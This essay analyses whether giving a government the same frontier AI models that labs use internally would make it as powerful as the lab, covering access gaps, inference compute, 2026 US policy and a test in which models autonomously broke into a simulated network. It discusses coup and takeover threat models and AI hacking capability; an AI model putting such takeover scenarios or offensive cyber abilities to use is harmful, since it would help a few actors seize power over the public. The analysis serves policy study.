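# Whether equal access to a frontier AI model gives a government equal power to the lab that built it

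## The proposal to give governments the models that labs use internally

Guaranteed government access is a proposed check on the companies that build the most capable AI. It would let a government use the strongest models a company runs for its own work, including those it has not put on sale, so that nobody inside the company would have abilities the state lacks. The idea comes from research on how AI could concentrate power, and parts of it entered American policy in 2026. Much of its appeal rests on the easily overlooked assumption that a government with the same model as the company would be as powerful as the company.

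### How a lab comes to have a stronger model than it sells

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a lab is a company that trains such models. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own chips, while everyone else has to go through the lab. During training, the lab saves versions of the model called checkpoints, and later ones are usually stronger. Inference is the use of a trained model for any task, from a one-line question to a large programming job, and inference compute is the chips and power this takes.

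Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the lab ever releases it. It usually starts long before any sale. The labs that built the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each had them for months before release, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did not plan to release that model for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two earlier examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT.

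Labs delay release partly to test a model and fix what they find, and sometimes because the model is dangerous. Anthropic held its model Mythos back from full public release because of its hacking abilities, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Labs also have commercial reasons to wait. A model that can do a researcher's job may be worth more to a lab used internally than sold, and selling it would give rivals the same tool. Delaney and Acharya mention a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and kept for its own engineers. Stix and colleagues expect labs to sell less of their best work over time, and perhaps never to release some models. They base this forecast on labs' incentives and admit that the public evidence for it is thin.

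The model a lab uses internally may also behave differently from the one it sells. Labs use safeguards such as refusal training, filters and usage rules to limit what public models will do for users. Their researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues think that safeguards on internal models are probably weaker overall, since safeguards often reduce capability and a lab has less reason to refine a product that customers won't see. They call this speculative. Labs publish almost nothing about what an internal model is allowed to do, such as whether it can change the lab's code or allocate itself computing power.

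Outsiders also don't know who inside a lab can use its internal models. The whole company might have access, or a few teams, or only the chief executive and a small circle. The smaller the group, the fewer people can object to what it does. The uses range from help with everyday tasks to "virtual workers" that take over the jobs of entire teams.

### The worry about exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what such a head start could do to a democracy. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Some of the dangers the paper describes come from AI systems that already work in the government or the army and obey one person, openly or in secret. The danger from exclusive access requires no such systems, only that a few people have much better AI than everybody else.

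The relevant abilities are those that help with taking power: cyber offence, weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion, and AI research, which helps improve all the others. Forethought means AI that beats top human experts in these fields, far beyond anything that existed in April 2025. The argument is about relative strength. If everyone had these abilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use them to stop it.

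Forethought expects the number of frontier projects to fall. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of AI models. One estimate put the cost of the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. If AI then speeds up AI research, the leading project pulls further ahead, and it can extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. A government might also merge the projects into one. Forethought lists this among the causes of concentration, which hints that it does not regard the state as neutral.

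Full access could also narrow to fewer people within each project. The models' dangerous abilities give managers a good reason to restrict what their staff can use, but a chief executive can demand an exemption, and so can a head of state who invokes national security. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but that reason for wide access disappears once AI does those jobs. Senior people can also direct more computing power to their own projects. With a large enough lead, they could develop weapons in secret, break into military systems, or plan a political campaign with better advice than any opponent has.

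Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders have tended to track AI progress by watching for new data centres and chip purchases, so they might not notice a lab that advances quickly without either because its internal model improves its software. In their hypothetical example, better algorithms normally make training three times as efficient each year, so that the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later, and an internal model raises the yearly factor from three to nine. The time *t*, in years, that the lab then needs for a normal year's progress satisfies 9^*t* = 3, so *t* = ½, or six months. The ninefold figure is assumed rather than measured, but at that rate the lab would make two normal years' progress between annual reports to a regulator.

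It is harder to judge how serious the political danger is. Companies have rarely staged coups, and the precedents mostly involve rich American firms in poor countries. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He was more definite that labs have exclusive access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it.

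### What Forethought would share, and with whom

Forethought recommends sharing different abilities with different recipients. It rejects publishing everything, which would end exclusive access, because some of these abilities would be dangerous if terrorists or hostile states had them.

| Ability | Who should have it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A restricted group, with no wide sharing | Several government bodies, legislative as well as executive, oversee the work; labs do none of it without government supervision |
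| Cyber | At first only those who secure critical systems, especially in labs and the military; others later | Several parties monitor even defensive use, since the search for flaws looks much the same whether the aim is to fix or to exploit them |
| AI research | Lab employees from several teams, auditors, and evaluators such as AI safety institutes | No single team or small group of executives has much stronger abilities than the others, through better models or through more compute |
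| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise lab employees and board members, auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments, among others | These outsiders get the same level of access as the head of state and the lab's executives |

The rule for strategy comes closest to guaranteeing equal access, because it bases outsiders' access on what the most powerful insiders have. Even under this rule, the government is one of many recipients, and "government" includes legislators from more than one party. If a lab does not share a strategic ability, Forethought proposes that trusted outsiders at least be able to see the records of its use.

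Forethought does not propose the simpler plan of giving everything to the executive branch and letting it watch the labs, because heads of state are among the people it fears. In one of its scenarios, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier development under a new agency, and gains sole personal use of a vast AI workforce. He uses it to help him win landslide elections, watch the population and pick legal fights with opponents, until he can dissolve the legislature without serious resistance. Forethought rates the risk of a coup as very high whenever any single actor holds a dangerous ability, so moving exclusive access from a lab's chief executive to a president would not reduce the danger. Davidson told AXRP that somebody still had to work out exactly which bodies should receive which abilities.

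American policy in 2026 adopted the proposal's idea of giving the government access to models, but mostly left out its idea of spreading that access. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department evaluate their models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). By then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and hacking for the American government, was testing Mythos. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to have early access, Defense One reported. An executive order then created a 30-day review window. The review is voluntary and includes no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier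 Models* (2026). By late August, a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" models, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

During the 30-day review, according to Fortune (2026), submitted models would sit in high-security environments and the lab's own employees would have only limited use of them. Government testers might therefore have better access for that month than the people who built the model. It is unclear how often this would happen. In October the administration had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it would cover among the things outsiders could not tell. The Commerce Department and the NSA both belong to the executive branch, so by Forethought's standard these arrangements share access with too few parts of government.

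### The argument in four premises

Forethought claims that sharing makes a seizure of power less likely. It does not claim that a government with access would be a lab's equal. That stronger conclusion needs an argument of its own, in which "lab insiders" are the executives and staff who can use a lab's unreleased models:

1. Lab insiders have an advantage because they have a model that others lack.
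2. Guaranteed access gives the government that model.
3. Two parties with the same model get the same capacity from AI.
4. Two parties with the same capacity from AI have equal power.

Therefore, guaranteed access makes the government and the lab insiders equal in power.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 explains why someone would propose sharing the model rather than, say, the lab's chips or money.

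Premise 2 is open to doubt because the evaluation agreements are voluntary, and no statute requires labs to submit models before release, as The Next Web noted. A model that a lab never intends to release might not be reviewed at all. Premise 3 is open to doubt because a lab can share a model while inference compute stays concentrated, as Forethought acknowledges. Most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems also work for the labs, according to Tech Policy Press. Premise 4 is open to doubt because AI needs something to act through. Davidson told AXRP that a rival's AI could analyse and recommend, but could not take over robots the government controls or exercise the legal authority of a public office.

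## What equal access and equal power mean

Access to an AI model can mean anything from hearing about it to holding a copy. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wanted access to "all" models, but his remarks did not make clear what kind. DiMolfetta pointed out that it could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving one for security tests of classified networks. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, the EU's code of practice for AI companies likewise asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it.

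### Degrees of access

The arrangements in this table run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| What the government gets | Who can see its queries | Who can end its use | What the lab can still do that the government cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A briefing | Nobody, because it makes none | The lab, by telling it less | Use the model at all, and choose what to report |
| Supervised testing | Usually the lab, unless the test runs in a classified setting | The lab, if the agreement is voluntary | Put the model to work every day |
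| Use through the lab's servers, with safeguards | The lab, within any limits the contract sets | The lab, or anyone who can give the lab orders | Make requests that the safeguards block |
| Use through the lab's servers, without safeguards | The lab, within any limits the contract sets | The lab, or anyone who can give the lab orders | Retrain the model, connect it to internal systems, and decide how many chips each user gets |
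| A copy on government-run or classified servers | The government, and any contractor that runs the servers | The government or its contractor; the lab can only withhold support and updates | Retrain the model, and move on to a better one |
| The weights, with the right to train them further | The government | Nobody outside the government, short of a court | Draw on the data, methods and staff that produced the model |
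| Every new checkpoint as it appears | Depends on where the checkpoints run | The lab can stop deliveries, but cannot take back weights it has handed over | Run more copies, with more experienced staff and better tools |

A lab that can read a government's queries can learn what the government is worried about. If investigators used a lab's service to look into that lab, the lab's staff might be able to follow the investigation. A lab that can end the service also has power over every agency that depends on it.

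The order is only rough, because access varies in several ways at once. A government tester might have an unreleased model without safeguards for two weeks, while a ministry has a released model with safeguards for years. The ministry gets more work done even though the tester has the better model. Delivery of new checkpoints is a promise about when the government gets access to them, and a lab could keep it by hosting each checkpoint on its own servers or by handing over the weights.

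### Five sources of an access gap

*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses "model access gap" for the difference between what a lab's employees can use and what outsiders can. It lists five sources:

1. Non-release: the lab keeps its best models to itself, or shares them only with chosen partners.
2. Delay: the lab does release a model, but uses it internally first.
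3. Safeguards: outsiders get a version that refuses some of the requests insiders can make.
4. Cost and rate limits: outsiders cannot afford as much use as insiders have, or the lab does not allow it.
5. Elicitation: insiders get better work out of the same model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a particular kind of task.

The post ranks them in this order, from most to least severe, but the ranking is a guess, and the outsiders it discusses are mostly safety researchers and auditors. It sets governments aside because they have other ways to pressure a lab, and the order could be quite different for them. Non-release may not affect the armed forces at all, since the post lists the military among the partners that might get a model nobody else can buy. Safeguards could matter far more to a spy agency than to a typical researcher, because the agency wants the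 hacking abilities that labs most want to block.

The post probably underrates how much safeguards hinder even researchers. Its author had not heard safety researchers complain about refusals, but several did in the replies. One said that safeguards against hacking had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. A Forethought researcher who had used Anthropic's model Fable for about five days said it blocked work on strategy and concepts "reasonably often".

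The author also expects elicitation to matter little, because a model tuned for a lab's tasks should do well on other people's. The author makes an exception for work unlike the lab's own, such as policy questions and reasoning that is hard to check. Much government work fits that description. The author thinks charities could pay for the best models if labs charged them no markup. A government could surely pay too, but money does not help if the lab has no chips to spare.

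Another reply is that using a model to get work done requires different access from studying the model itself. Someone who studies it needs to inspect its internals and fine-tune it, while someone who uses it mostly needs to run it at high volume. A government may want to do both, and an agreement that is generous for one purpose can be nearly useless for the other.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare what employees and customers get from the same underlying model. Customers get the model with safeguards, through an interface that meters and logs their use. Employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before any request. Their version may also read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems.

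A copy of the weights includes none of this. Some of it would be no use to a government. A ministry, for example, has little need to edit Google's code. It would need the equivalent for its own records and computers, and it would have to build that itself. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems tend to change continuously, because no customers depend on a stable version. A government and a lab that start with the same model might therefore have different ones within days.

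### What would count as equal

The argument for equality assumes that equal access gives both sides the same capacity from AI, and that a government can be guaranteed equal access. A broader definition of "equal access" makes the first premise more plausible and the second less so. If it includes equal numbers of chips, equally good staff and the same tools, both sides get the same capacity almost by definition, but a guarantee would require something close to handing over half the company, which no government has proposed. If it only means that officials can log in to the same model, a guarantee is feasible, but it is doubtful that they would get anything like the same capacity.

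A useful definition lies between the two. A government has equal access if it can use the same checkpoint as lab insiders, from the same day, for purposes it chooses and without safeguards that insiders don't face. The lab must also be unable to watch or stop that use. Such access removes the gaps between government and lab that come from unreleased models, delayed access and safeguards. The definition leaves out chips, staff and tools, so how much they matter remains an open question.

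### American arrangements in 2026

None of the American arrangements that became public in 2026 meets this definition. Briefings are the weakest of them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from late 2025, call for quarterly summaries of internal use. Kwon and Casper found that regulators receive confidential summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and cannot check them independently. Both laws also leave important terms undefined, including how "extensively" a lab must use a model internally before the duty applies.

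The testing agreements give the government much deeper access. By May the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, the agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. CAISI's testers may therefore face almost as few safeguards as lab insiders do. But the agreements are for evaluation and research, not for using the models in the rest of the government's work.

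The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added the voluntary preview of up to 30 days. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The government gets access before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", and the order allows for conditions on confidentiality and use. Because the 30 days count back from that release, the preview does not cover a model that a lab plans to keep for itself.

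When a lab does release a model, the preview window is short compared with the time the lab has already had it. If the government had previewed GPT-4 for 30 days, and no other partners had been given access, OpenAI's staff would have had the model to themselves for about five of their six months with it. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which would have reduced that to about three months. Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The White House adviser David Sacks praised the change because labs could now take part without delaying releases.

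A lab that declines the preview still cannot refuse the label, as the think-tank head Christopher Koopman wrote on X. The label gives the NSA some say over labs that stay out, though the agency would struggle to test a model that exists only inside a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

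The detailed rules are in the unpublished framework, which the White House finished in August, and press reports are the main source for its contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and requires detailed logs of who uses a submitted model. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. That timing makes sense for a safety test, which should examine the product people will use. But it works against a government trying to keep up with lab insiders, who may well be using something newer by then.

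Some early access took place without the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google said in July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and that officials worked with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6. In September more than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the rules. They objected in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government was getting "priority access" to very powerful technology on terms the public could not see. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them under a published law.

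Most officials who use AI do so through a company's servers. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini for Government as the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for 3 million civilian and military staff. According to Google Cloud (2025), Gemini handles unclassified work there and runs on Google's commercial cloud, which the government has accredited. This access can lag behind what the public can buy. DiMolfetta reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and that federal customers got it in August through the company's government-approved service.

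*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, is meant to fix that. It gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Small Wars Journal (2026) read this as a tacit admission that bureaucracy had left the military behind. The official aim was also modest, because it was only to catch up with the public, and lab insiders are ahead of the public.

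The memorandum is more ambitious about who can end the government's use, directing agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. That soon proved difficult. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 that summer, during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. The agency did not control its own access to the model, and the government itself partly caused the interruption.

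Even so, the NSA's use of Mythos may be the closest public example of the proposed arrangement. According to DiMolfetta, the agency has special terms with Anthropic and has experimentally used versions of the model to probe the defences of American military networks and to test how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic initially withheld the model from the public. Kosiba did not disclose whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

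Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. It asks companies for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of these measures lets the government use a model. As Görgen (2026) complained in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the accord also names no public authority to receive the reports, so it does not guarantee the government a briefing.

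### Rights, abilities and three kinds of power

A government with equal access to a model would still need the ability to benefit from it. In *A Theory of Access* (2003), Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso, who study forests and other natural resources, distinguish property, the right to benefit from things, from access, the ability to benefit from them. AI policy usually uses "access" more narrowly, to mean permission and a connection. A village may have a legal right to its forest but earn nothing from it because it has no saws, truck or buyer. Ribot and Peluso list technology, capital, markets, labour, knowledge and authority among the things that turn a right into an ability.

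Someone can also benefit from a model without any right to use it, as a thief could with stolen weights and enough chips, or a manager could by using a model against company rules. This matters for the worry about lab insiders, because their advantage depends on what they can do with a model, not on whether anyone has authorised it.

Ribot and Peluso also distinguish between controlling access and maintaining it. Those who control access decide whether others benefit, and those who maintain it spend effort or money to stay on good terms with whoever decides. An agency that uses a model through the lab's servers is maintaining access that the lab controls. A contract that forbids the lab to switch the model off gives the agency a right to keep using it, while a copy on the agency's own servers gives it the ability to do so, at least until the copy is out of date.

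Power has at least three meanings that bear on the argument. One is the ability to do things, such as find a flaw in software, design a drug or plan a campaign. AI adds to this directly. Another is the ability to make someone else comply, which the political scientist Robert Dahl defined in 1957 as getting a person to do what they would not otherwise do. Law, force, money and control of something the other side needs can all achieve this. The third is the ability to resist, which means carrying on when somebody tries to stop or compel you. Someone can have this ability without having as much of the other two. For example, a bank with well-maintained computers can keep hackers out without being able to hack anyone.

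The argument for equality treats these as the same thing. Its third premise is that the same model gives both sides the same capacity, meaning the ability to do things. Its fourth premise goes from equal capacity to equal power in general, which includes the power to compel or resist each other.

Suppose a ministry has the weights of the strongest model, the right to train them further and every new checkpoint, but no suitable chips. Its access is equal by the definition above, but for the moment it can do nothing with the model. It could rent chips, but some of the companies with the most to rent, such as Google and Microsoft, also build frontier models and could cut it off. The American government evidently sees the problem, since the June memorandum also orders a plan for secure AI computing facilities. The ministry could still issue orders and perhaps requisition a data centre, but it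 could have done that without the weights. The weights do give it some protection against a later refusal, because once it finds chips it can start without the lab's permission.

Suppose a lab has a better model than the government but no police. It can do things the government can't, perhaps in hacking or weapons research, but it can't arrest anyone, levy a tax or make a law. It can pay people, persuade them, or threaten to withdraw a service they rely on, but these methods work better on customers than on a state with an army. The lab also has limited ability to resist the government, because even if its model helps it argue well in court, it can't stop officers with a warrant from shutting down a data centre.

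That holds only while the lab's model cannot change who obeys whom. If the model could break into military systems, or help its owners win over the officials who would carry out the warrant, it would let the lab make others comply. Forethought's scenarios depend on this happening, and it becomes more likely as the lab's lead grows. A government with the same model would still not be the lab's equal in every respect, but it could search its own networks for the flaws that the lab's model would find, and repair them before anyone used them.

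## Inference compute: how many copies each side can run, and for how long

A government would need chips to search its networks with a lab's model, and even with equal access it might run only one copy for every hundred that the lab runs. A hundredfold lead in copies gives a big advantage on some tasks and almost none on others.

### From chips to copies

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than an English word. To write each token, the chips run a calculation with many billions of multiplications. A frontier model is usually too big for one chip, so the operator splits its weights across a group of chips that handles many requests at once. Each extra request slows the others slightly but raises the total output, until the chips run out of memory or computing time.

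The total number of tokens produced per second is a convenient measure of inference compute. Dividing it by the speed of one copy gives the number of copies that can run at once. A copy here is a single session of the model working on its own task, and many copies can share one set of weights. For example, if a data centre produces a million tokens a second and each copy writes 50 a second, it can run 20,000 copies at once. These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary widely with the model, the chips and the length of the text.

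The owner can also use the tokens for longer reasoning. Many models write out their working before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. The same data centre can process 8.6 million problems a day at 10,000 tokens each, or 86,400 at a million tokens each. A party with few chips must choose between long reasoning on a few problems and short reasoning on many.

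Spare chips also allow repeated attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and somebody can tell when one has worked, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 5 percent, ten attempts give a 40 percent chance and a hundred give more than 99 percent, so further attempts add little. When *p* is 0.01 percent, a hundred attempts give only a 1 percent chance, while 10,000 give 63 percent. A party with enough chips for 10,000 attempts would probably solve such a problem, while a party limited to a hundred would probably fail. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, *p* is zero and more chips will not help.

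Time can partly make up for a lack of chips. A thousand copies running for 20 weeks provide the same total running time as 20,000 copies running for one week, but the result comes 19 weeks later, and the service has to keep running throughout, which a government cannot take for granted. DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that parts of the NSA lost access to the model in June 2026, which left those offices unable to run any copies.

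### A simple model of copies and output

A rough formula for the work a party gets from AI in a given time is

*W* = *q* × *N*^*a*

where *W* is the useful work, *q* is the quality of each copy, *N* is the number of copies on the task, and *a* is an exponent between zero and one. The exponent is below one because extra copies usually add less than the first ones did. They duplicate each other's work, or wait for a step that another copy has to finish. They also tend to try the most promising ideas first, which leaves worse ones for the copies that come later.

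If a lab and a government have the same model and use it equally well, *q* is the same for both. The ratio of their output is then the ratio of their copies, raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 0.5, which means taking the square root, a lab with a hundred times as many copies produces ten times as much output, so the government would need ten weeks to do what the lab does in one.

| Lead in copies | Lead in output if *a* = 0.3 | If *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 0.8 | If *a* = 1 |
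|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.2 times | 6.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 4 times | 10 times | 40 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 8 times | 32 times | 251 times | 1,000 times |

The exponent *a* depends on the task, and nobody knows its value for most of the tasks in this debate. It should be close to one for translating a million intercepted messages, because each message is a separate job, and close to zero for a proof in which every step depends on the one before. The value of 0.5 is only a convenient middle. But unless *a* is close to zero, a party with far more copies gets noticeably more work from the same model, so sharing the model does not give both sides the same capacity.

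The relevant number is how many copies each side puts on the contested task, which may be a small part of what it can run, since labs also have customers to serve. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lab can run a million copies and a government 10,000. If the lab puts 5 percent of its copies on the task and the government puts half, the lab has 50,000 copies working on it and the government has 5,000. The lab's lead in copies shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold, and its lead in output from tenfold to about threefold. In an emergency the lab could take chips away from its customers, but it would lose revenue, and the customers would notice.

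### The classified chip shortage

American spy agencies ran short of suitable chips in the spring of 2026. According to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the shortage made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which needs a data centre with a very large power supply and special liquid cooling. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build such facilities.

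Cloud companies can move chips between commercial customers as demand changes, but they can't lend spare commercial capacity to classified networks, which never connect to the public internet and run in separate data centres with stricter security. They also can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre for secret work. An agency therefore needs enough secure chips for its busiest week, or its analysts have to wait. Agencies could do some of the work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

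Mythos caused less trouble because it could also run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently. To get around the shortage, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain threat. At the time, Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract that barred use of the model on Americans' data and left out the right to "any lawful use" that the Pentagon had demanded. Officials said the spy agencies were comfortable with these limits because the law already restricts what they can do at home. Even so, an agency that can run only a few of the best models has little bargaining power with the labs that make them.

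OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency needed a separate agreement, as well as more chips, before it could use the company's models on any hardware.

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to build infrastructure for Grace Blackwell chips, and began moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. Even if the money had come at once, the secure data centres would have taken a long time to build. The agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services the year before. In July another supplier appeared, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. It will work with the defence contractor Leidos to run its cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US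 spies*). CoreWeave does not build frontier models, though labs are among its biggest customers.

Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and by early December there was no public sign that it had. On 24 June the administration asked for $67.1 billion in extra defence funding for 2026, including $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026). That line is large enough to include the chips, but the published request does not itemise it. The War Department, the administration's name for the Defense Department, justified the extra money partly by arguing that America had to invest in computing and AI. It also complained that its budget cycle fixes requests years before it can spend the money. At a closed hearing on 1 July, several House members reportedly asked for more details.

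The regular budget for 2027 doesn't show whether Congress has paid for the chips either. In August the Senate Intelligence Committee put the amounts for each programme in a classified annex to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill has eleven sections on AI, but none deals with the agencies' own supply of chips. The administration's total request for the National Intelligence Program is public, at $81.9 billion, and the chips would cost about 11 percent of that. The separate bill that would provide money for defence and intelligence comes to nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. It was still a draft on 19 November, when Lawrence (2026) wrote *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Congress may have paid for some of the chips in secret, but a lab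 that needs more capacity can lease it without waiting for Congress.

### The dispute over wider access to Mythos

A government that uses a model through the lab's servers also has to share the lab's chips with other users. At the end of April 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse of the model's hacking abilities. They also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the government's own service worse.

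Anthropic denied this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said, adding that the company was discussing further partners with the government.

It is hard to tell who was right. The government also had a security reason to keep the group small, and a company that sells computing has a reason to deny a shortage. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering a fundraising round partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned outages and peak-hour usage limits on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. But a company can be short of chips for a mass-market chatbot and still have enough for 120 selected organisations, particularly if it gives them priority.

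Suppose Anthropic had a fixed supply of chips for Mythos and divided it equally among its users. Going from 50 users to 120 would leave each one with 58 percent fewer copies and, by the formula with an exponent of 0.5, about 35 percent less output. Real contracts don't divide capacity this way, and the NSA may well have had a reserved share. Without one, the government's output would have depended on how many other customers the lab took on, even though the government's access to the model stayed the same.

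A guarantee of access would therefore have to specify how much the government can use the model, as well as which model it gets. The government could reserve capacity by contract, run the model on its own chips, or keep a strategic compute reserve for emergencies. In April it instead pressed the lab to serve fewer customers, which an ordinary customer could hardly have done.

### A break-in for $168

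A British test published in December 2026 showed that a frontier model can do dangerous work on very little compute, so a government with few chips may not be as far behind a lab as the evidence above suggests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network built by the institute, which is a government body. The institute leaves a way in for models to find in its easier networks, such as the one that Mythos Preview was the first to beat in April, but it planted none in Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

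| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

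Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. They had no login credentials but effectively began with a foothold inside the network. They had no internet access, which presumably made the task harder. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. Breaking into a real, well-defended company could cost far more than $168.

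The institute, a government body, had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched the model. For this task, it therefore had close to the same access as OpenAI's own staff. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which together would have cost about $2,000 at the median price. OpenAI could not have improved on that success rate by spending more.

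Running the attempts in parallel would have been faster, though. The twelve runs were separate attempts, so anyone who started them all at once would have broken in after 5.3 hours, compared with a median of 15.4 hours. Twelve times as many copies would have made the break-in about three times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.43. Twelve runs on one network are weak evidence, but they fit the assumption that each extra copy helps less than the last.

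Dividing GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the test by its median time gives a rough price of $11 an hour per copy. At that price, the $800 million that the White House moved would keep about 8,000 copies running continuously for a year, and the $9 billion would pay for more than 90,000. These figures give only a sense of scale, because chips last for several years, secure data centres cost more than ordinary ones, and the price of using a model may include the lab's profit.

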